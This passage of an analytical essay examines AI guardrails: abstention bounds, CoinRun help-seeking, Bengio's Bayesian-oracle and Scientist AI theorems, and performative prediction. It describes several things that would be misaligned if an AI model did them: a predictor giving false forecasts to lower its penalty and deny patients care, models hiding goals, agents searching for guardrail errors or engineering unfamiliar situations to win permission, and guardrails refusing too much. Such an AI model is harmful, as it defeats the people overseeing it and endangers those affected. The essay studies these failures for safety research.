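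Suppose each possible rule is an interval, with the answer 1 inside it and 0 outside. In the earlier example, the training inputs were between −1 and 0 and the new inputs between 1 and 2. The intervals from −0.5 to 0 and from −0.5 to 2 both fit all the training data but disagree on every new input, so the learner abstains on all of them.

If the true rule is among those considered, then with $n$ training and $n$ test examples, two rates are both at most roughly

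$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. One is the share of test examples that the learner answers wrongly, and the other is how often it abstains on examples like the training ones. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of rules is, and for intervals it is 2. With 20,000 examples of each kind, both rates are around 1%. There is no such limit for unfamiliar inputs. If they make up 30% of the test examples, the learner may abstain on all of them, for a total of about 31%.

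For a large neural network, $d is typically so big that the bound is too loose to be useful. A set of rules rich enough to include today's language models would probably contain one that disagrees with the classifier almost anywhere outside the training data, so the learner would abstain on nearly everything new. A Bayesian predictor with a simplicity prior avoids this by giving most such rules very little weight, but it loses the protection against error when the true rule is complicated.

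### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut argues that AI systems should detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help. People can't watch every system constantly, but one person might supervise many systems that ask only when they need help.

Plaut and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the video game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin had always been there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents made this error less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Plaut's group instead kept the original agent and gave it a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

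*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the preliminary version, in which the mentor chose one move each time the agent asked, then handed back control. The agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred move fell below a threshold. This agent got the coin more often than an agent without help, but less often than one that asked equally often at random moments. Trinh and colleagues watched the runs and found that the agent usually asked after reaching the wall and rarely when it met the coin on the way.

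They also tried Deep SVDD, a standard detector that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked best on the agent's internal representation of the screen, but even then it did only about as well as asking at random.

Trinh and colleagues trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, to find out how much better a rule could do. Both did far better than every other method. The system that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The system that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation probably leaves out the coin. If so, no method that relies on this representation can detect that the coin has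 moved.

Plaut reports a later version of the experiment in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. The baseline was now an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than this baseline, but a threshold on the agent's highest move probability did. The best method overall was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen.

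Plaut suggests that standard detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those researchers usually test detectors on. Asking for help with a fixed probability worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, so most of its requests came in levels where it needed help. The confidence threshold probably benefited from the new rules too, since even a late request now brought the mentor in for the rest of the level.

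Both simple methods depend on the wall being harmless. If touching it killed the agent, a request made there would come too late. Plaut proposes testing this case in a future experiment. An older study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), used levels of CoinRun in which the agent could die by falling into lava. Its ensembles were not significantly better than a single agent at avoiding the lava. The study suggests that the danger was hard to learn because the agent died some time after the jump that made its death unavoidable.

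Plaut and his collaborators have also proved that asking for help can work when mistakes are permanent. If one of two doors leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent that learns only by trial and error finds out which is which only after choosing. Their algorithm can ask a mentor for help. In the long run it performs almost as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. For example, if the number of requests equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%).

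The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one situation also applies in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun agent could not measure similarity perfectly, since it apparently did not detect the one difference that mattered.

A second theorem covers an agent with no mentor that can fall back on a safe action with zero reward, such as doing nothing. The agent learns nothing when it abstains, so it has to take some risks. It starts with situations close to its training and slowly moves to less familiar ones, which works if rewards change gradually across situations and the situations arise independently.

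### Planning for the worst plausible theory

A guardrail can also use rival theories without averaging them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose finding the plausible theory that predicts the highest chance of harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Whether an action is blocked depends heavily on which theories count as plausible.

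Suppose three theories about a new compound have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and they put the chance of harm at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9. The Bayesian average is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.08 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.0205$$

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and write $p_i$ for the posterior of the $i$-th. They keep that theory if

$$p_i \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + \dots + p_i)$$

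for a cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second theory therefore stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the third stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.02.

| Cut-off, $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | All three | 0.9 |
| Between 0.02 and 0.082 | First two | 0.02 |
| Above 0.082 | First only | 0.001 |

With a low cut-off, the rule is far more cautious than the average. With a higher cut-off, it is slightly less cautious, because it gives the third theory no weight, while the average gives it some.

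If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by any theory the rule keeps. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory's posterior stays above $\delta$ times its prior, and therefore above $\alpha$, so the rule never drops the true theory.

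This method requires exact posteriors, rather than a network's approximations, and a prior that gives the true theory a probability above zero. Unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't require new data to resemble old data.

The condition on $\alpha$ is very demanding. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability when the true theory has a prior of 0.1, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the rule keeps all three theories about the compound. Under Bengio's simplicity prior, a true theory that takes 20 bits to write down has a prior of about one in a million. Then $\alpha$ must be below about one in 20 million, and the rule will keep many far-fetched theories. Engineers also can't know how low $\alpha$ needs to be, because nobody knows which theory is true.

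Keeping unlikely theories can help a guardrail block tampering with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, like the honest predictor and the imitator in the diamond example. A low enough cut-off keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before there are any false records to learn from.

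### The cost of refusing

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%. The average of about 2% would let the factory release its compound, while the worst-theory rule with a low cut-off would block it. If the posteriors are well calibrated, using the average for 1,000 unrelated proposals with the same numbers would allow all of them and cause harm about 20 times. The worst-theory rule would prevent those harms but would also refuse about 980 harmless actions. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if one harm is at least 48 times as bad as losing one harmless action, which may well be true of poisoning a river but probably not of a chatbot recommending a bad restaurant.

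Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever paid a random reward, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The agent had 1,024 equally probable theories about the levers and up to 25 pulls per game. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail setting.

With $\alpha$ near 0, the worst-theory rule rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected very few pulls and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the Bayesian average. A 95% guarantee would have required $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the rule rejects almost every pull.

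The game favoured averaging because the researchers drew the true theory from the same prior that the agent used. The worst-theory rule should be more useful when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, but the experiment didn't test that.

It did show how an overall success rate can mislead. At high values of $\alpha$, the rule overestimated the chance of harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for safer levers, where overestimates prevented little harm. For levers with a true 0.5 chance of harm, the rule usually underestimated that chance.

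A system that takes many actions needs a much stricter risk limit on each one. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. With a stricter limit, the system refuses more often.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so more evidence would not necessarily reduce unnecessary refusals. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe actions. Bengio worries less about too much caution than about missing a theory, but people may switch off a guardrail that blocks most of their useful requests.

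In some settings, models can be made more cautious with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and another language model rated the results for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Adding instructions on when to quit, for example if the model couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

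This is encouraging, because anyone can add a few sentences to a prompt. But the experiment used only one benchmark. It also didn't test a prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may have come from reminding the models about safety rather than from the option to quit.

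## Does epistemic caution make an accurate predictor safe?

Epistemic caution makes a predictor safer only if the guardrail refuses when the predictor is uncertain, and the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues define does not always do this. They use the same guardrail in two separate arguments for safety. The first, the limit argument, is that a predictor close enough to the ideal posterior is safe behind an adequate guardrail. The second is their main theorem, which is meant to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor at any stage, even long before the predictor gets close to the ideal posterior.

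### What the guardrail compares

The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance of harm if it withholds the answer. For a harmful event $H$ that the designers choose, and a context $c$, it calculates

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the change in the log-odds of harm. The system withholds the answer if the change is at least a threshold $\alpha$.

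| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Change in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | Released |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 3.75 | Withheld |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | Released |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Released |

The comparison isolates how much the answer adds to the risk. Without the comparison, a hospital's system might have to refuse every question about a patient who was already likely to die. But a fixed threshold on the change in log-odds allows much larger increases in probability when the background risk is high. Going from 0.50 to 0.67 changes the log-odds by about as much as going from 0.01 to 0.02, though the first adds 17 percentage points and the second only one.

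The predictor's uncertainty protects people in the case of the factory owner who wants to release a new compound into a river. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.01 without the release, and two equally probable hypotheses put it at 0.99 and 0.01 with the release. The average of the two is 0.5, which raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6, so the guardrail blocks the answer.

Suppose the predictor returns 0.5 for both cases. The change is zero, so the system releases the answer at any positive threshold. Releasing it is right if the predictor has good evidence that the compound is harmless and is only unsure whether the river is already poisoned. It is reckless if the predictor returned 0.5 twice because it had learned nothing useful about this kind of chemistry. The rule treats these situations identically, and neither counts as a failure of caution, because 0.5 is never a confident answer.

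Averaging over hypotheses can cancel out even the predictor's doubt about the action itself. Suppose patients with a certain disease have a 0.5 chance of dying, and the predictor gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that a new drug raises this chance to 0.9, and that it lowers it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the guardrail lets the system recommend the drug. A rule that used the worst plausible hypothesis would compare 0.9 with 0.5 and block the recommendation.

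In his 2025 talk, Bengio recommended not acting whenever the AI is unsure whether an action is harmful. The comparison rule doesn't do this by itself, but a second check could. Bengio described one in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject questions with unreliable answers. This would catch the uninformed 0.5, provided that the reliability estimate is itself good on unfamiliar questions.

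The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. If a paramedic asks for the antidote to a poison, the patient could die without an answer. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action.

### The limit argument

Write $a_H(Q)$ for the risk that a whole deployment adds, meaning the difference in the log-odds of $H$ between running the predictor behind its guardrail and withholding every answer. Designers choose a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$. As training brings the predictor $Q_t$ closer to the ideal posterior, its guarded behaviour should approach that of the ideal posterior behind the same guardrail, so

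$$\lim_{t \to \infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$$

The equality requires the predictor to be accurate, and the inequality requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately does not establish the second condition. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is 0.1 and the system gives 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the changes add up, the total increase is 5, which raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

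Designers could instead divide a total budget among the answers. With a budget of 0.7 and 100 answers, each could add at most 0.007. But designers would first have to show how the changes combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to whoever builds a specific system. To avoid infinite log-odds, the formula also treats any probability below a floor, $\varepsilon$, as equal to $\varepsilon$. With a floor of one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million would count as no change.

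In this argument, epistemic caution is a by-product of accuracy. Caution matters more before the limit, when it makes confident errors about harm rare, but only if it holds at a strict enough level. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.01 whether or not the system releases an answer, while the ideal posterior puts it at 0.01 without the answer and 0.08 with it. Under the ideal posterior, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 2.15, so the guardrail should have blocked it. The predictor's error counts as a failure of caution at level 0.05 but not at level 0.1, because 0.08 falls between the two.

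Both risks in the definition of $a_H$ are calculated from the ideal posterior, so errors in the ideal posterior don't count against the system. In the earlier example of misleading drug trials, the chance of liver damage was 0.01 under the ideal posterior, but the true chance was 0.9. If untreated patients also have a 0.01 chance, recommending the drug adds no risk by this measure. Under the limit argument, the system would count as safe even if nine out of ten patients who took the drug suffered liver damage.

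### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

No real training run reaches the limit, and a predictor might become dangerous on the way there. Theorem 5.26 of the paper addresses this possibility. A predictor counts as dangerous if its added risk, $a_H(Q)$, exceeds $A_{\text{safe}}$. The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss.

Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when networks start from random weights, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step $t$ of training,

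$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most $C \times R$, so the average over bands is too. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training multiplies the share by a billion, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the argument that $C$ and $R$ are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

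They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. They expect $R$ to be small because the harms they consider, such as an AI escaping human control, require many errors that fit together.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do. The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare in every band of loss, including the very low bands, where every network predicts well. A typical random network is plausibly harmless because it can't do anything useful, but this is weak evidence about networks in the very low bands, since almost no random networks fall there.

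Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need this stronger claim and suggest testing it by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

If engineers start training from an existing language model, $R$ also has to describe that model instead of a random network, and the model may already have learned to deceive people. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantees, though he thinks it is still worth trying. He thinks the mathematics probably won't apply to the first rough systems, including the first guardrails.

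The theorem also excludes what Bengio and colleagues call "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" due to a lack of data or computation, because including them could make the bound too high to be useful. Suppose a single wrong prediction of "no harm" for a new compound is enough to poison a river, and 2% of the predictors in some band make that mistake. Then $R$ is at least 0.02, and with $C = 10$ the bound is at least 20%.

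Novelty tends to produce these mistakes. A gap in what a predictor has learned is enough to make it misjudge a new compound, even if it has no hidden goal or plan. Protection against such mistakes has to come from the predictor's caution, which rests on the convergence assumption. That assumption is most likely to fail on questions like those about new compounds.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

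To show how rare coordinated errors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users would take gradual influence, with perhaps 100 critical replies to each user, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000 of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

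Bengio applied the same reasoning to the board game Go in his talk. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, random play wins with a probability of $10^{-200}$.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. If each error has a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 together can be anything up to 1%, depending on how they are related. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 cannot recognise slowly growing emotional dependence, and so passes every harmful reply of that kind. The chance of all 10,000 errors is then at least one in 1,000.

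A network that plays Go well makes 100 good moves in a row because the same learned skill produces all of them. It learns that skill because training rewards winning, and Bengio's predictor would never get a comparable reward for causing harm. But a blind spot can develop without any reward for the errors it causes. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin in level after level because of one rule it had learned by accident.

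The guardrail's formula fails to block harmful replies if the predictor's estimate of harm does not depend on the chatbot's proposed reply, because the change in log-odds is then always zero and all 10,000 replies pass. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything would cause this. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting training with answers near 0.5 could help, if a dangerous error requires a low estimate of harm. That condition would hold for a guardrail that checked the probability of harm itself, but this one checks the change in log-odds, so it can pass a harmful reply even when the estimate is 0.5.

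A predictor that ignored every proposed action would get many training questions wrong, so its loss would be high. Bengio and colleagues make this point about broad errors generally, which tend to move a predictor into a different band. A narrower blind spot, limited to unfamiliar kinds of conversation, could leave the loss almost unchanged.

They also reply that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because $R$ is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors, and the 1% in the example is only illustrative. This is correct, so a shared blind spot does not refute the theorem, but it does remove the most striking reason to think that $R$ is tiny.

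Their appendix gives a more careful reason. Think of a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question. The training loss roughly fixes the arrow's length but not where it points, and a dangerous predictor's arrow must lie largely along the directions that matter for the harm. Suppose there are $d$ directions and a fraction $b$ of them matter. If the arrow is equally likely to point anywhere, the chance that those directions account for at least a share $v$ of its squared length, where $v$ is greater than $b$, is at most

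$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right)\right]$$

With a million questions, of which 10,000 matter, $b$ is 0.01. If a predictor is dangerous once $v$ reaches 0.05, the bound is about $10^{-9{,}000}$.

Real networks' errors do not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues say in Remark B.4 of the appendix that the bound weakens if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, where the predictor can change a lot while the loss hardly changes. Questions that training hardly ever scores lie along such directions, because being badly wrong about them adds almost nothing to the loss. If the 10,000 questions are all of an unfamiliar kind, a typical arrow might already have 5% of its squared length along them, and the bound would then offer no protection. The geometric argument is therefore weaker for new questions than for those that training scores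 heavily.

### Knowledge the predictor does not report

A predictor's internal activity might distinguish dangerous compounds from safe ones even if its answers do not. Bengio accepts this possibility, but thinks the predictor is safe enough if its confident answers can be trusted and people refuse to act on uncertain ones. The comparison rule weakens this defence, because the guardrail allows an action when the predictor returns 0.5 both with and without it, even if those answers don't reflect what the predictor has learned.

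More seriously, a network could learn a goal of its own, predict well during training and give misleading answers later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could behave in any way on inputs unlike its training data. But the paper suggests that training a model to predict is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because prediction is a simple objective.

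Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either appear in the statements that the Explainer proposes, which people can read, or require the network to coordinate its harmful errors without leaving any trace in those statements. They argue that predictors of the second kind are rare. The Explainer's statements help determine the final probability, so a plausible explanation that didn't support the answer would create inconsistencies, which training penalises.

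This reply implies that deception is harder, but it depends on the earlier claim about rarity. And a single hidden goal could cause thousands of errors at once.

### Predictions that change the outcome

An accurate forecast can be harmful when people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% death rate, while one of 70% or less leads to no extra care and a 90% death rate.

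Suppose the predictor gets a Brier penalty based on what happens after its forecast. If it forecasts 71%, only 20% of the patients die, and the expected penalty is 0.42. If it forecasts 70%, 90% of the patients die, and the expected penalty is 0.13, the lowest possible. A predictor that chose its forecasts to minimise this penalty would therefore keep these patients from getting the care they need.

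The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Honest forecasts of 20% and 90% lead to extra care and an expected penalty of 0.16. But if the predictor falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95%, the hospital withholds the care and only the accurate 90% forecast is scored. The false forecast therefore lowers the predictor's expected penalty to 0.09.

Bengio and colleagues remove this incentive with their rule against training on later outcomes. An honest predictor would then forecast a death rate of 20% with extra care and 90% without it, and the hospital could choose extra care. This works well if the hospital asks both questions, but the problem remains if it asks only for a single forecast. When no forecast is consistent with its own effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest the system can choose one that comes closest. Here that is 70%, which misses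 the resulting death rate by 20 points, while any forecast above 70% misses by more than 50.

The guardrail might block the 70% forecast, depending on what the hospital does when it gets no forecast. If the hospital provides extra care by default, releasing the forecast raises the chance of death from 20% to 90%, a change of 3.6 in log-odds, and a threshold of 1 would block the forecast. If it doesn't, the chance of death is 90% with or without the forecast, so the system releases it.

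Hudson also lists ways a predictor might learn to influence outcomes even if nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts. For example, it might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might generalise badly from historical records to situations where it has influence. Removing the reward for influence makes such behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

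Bengio and colleagues try to strengthen the protection with a symmetry condition, which requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of equally probable futures. Their example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time, where forecasting "right" makes a step to the right more likely. A symmetric predictor can't steer the point towards +5 from everywhere, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the point towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The condition also applies only to the training process, so an individual trained predictor can still break the symmetry if its errors favour one side.

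Hudson's remedy is to reward each of two predictors with its own score minus the other's. A predictor then gains nothing by influencing the hospital's choice, because that changes both scores. If one predictor falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95% and the other honestly puts it at 20%, the hospital can act on the more favourable forecast, and the first predictor loses when only 20% of the patients die. In a small simulated environment, this method improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. But the main proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. If both had the same blind spot, they would make the same error and neither would lose to the other.

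### From predictor to agent

A predictor without goals can become part of a system that has goals. For example, a navigation program could query a predictor at each junction for the turn most likely to get the car to the airport, and then take that turn. The predictor only returns probabilities, but the car heads for the airport and takes another route if a road is closed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, raised the criticism that the plan's predictor would be easy to turn into such a system.

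Bengio agreed that the conversion is possible and intends to use it. He wants to build an agent by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics would provide similar guarantees for this agent, but the July paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor out of its scope.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the answer to a harmless question could be dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, for example, the answer could include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to block such an answer, but this works only if the predictor recognises that the proposed agent is dangerous, and the agent may be unlike anything in the predictor's data.

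The same post argues that a system can't learn causes without acting on the world, because the same correlations can fit many causal explanations. Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that the data can include records of what other people and systems did and what happened next. Those records contain evidence about causes, but they can't settle what an untested compound will do. An ideal posterior should therefore often remain uncertain about this, and a good guardrail should act on that uncertainty.

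Wiblin also reports that critics, whom he does not name, doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late. He himself questioned whether training for truth would produce more capable systems, because if it did, he would expect AI companies to be investing in it already. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

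A guardrail that rarely errs on ordinary proposals can err often on proposals that an agent has selected. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 5,000 harmful plans then has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. If an agent picks the plan with the best predicted results, then even without harmful intent it will tend to favour plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, because those look better than they are.

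Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail can hold against an opponent with complete freedom to search for its errors. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent never optimises heavily where the guardrail is unsure. This could work for an agent that its developers control, but it would not protect against errors the guardrail makes confidently. It also doesn't help against outsiders who search for errors.

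Another way to restrain an agent is to let it do only what a trusted person might do, according to a predictor that imitates that person. Uncertainty can make this design less safe. Suppose an agent helps to run a dam and may take only actions to which the predictor assigns a probability of at least 1%. In thousands of records of a familiar alarm, operators left the emergency gates closed, so the predictor puts the chance of opening them at one in 100,000 and the agent may not open them. During an alarm that no operator has ever faced, the predictor has no good evidence about what an operator would do. It assigns about 5% to each of 20 possible actions, so the agent may take any of them, including opening the gates.

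The imitator is epistemically cautious in both cases. Its doubt about harm would have made a guardrail stricter, but its doubt about what a trusted person would do makes this rule more lenient. An agent that benefited from opening the gates could get permission by first creating a situation that no operator had faced.

One fix is to allow an action only if every plausible hypothesis about the operator gives it a probability of at least 1%. If the 5% for opening the gates comes from one hypothesis that gives it a probability of 100% and 19 that give it 0%, the new rule forbids it. In a strange enough situation, the rule may forbid every action, so the agent would need a person to call or a safe action to fall back on.
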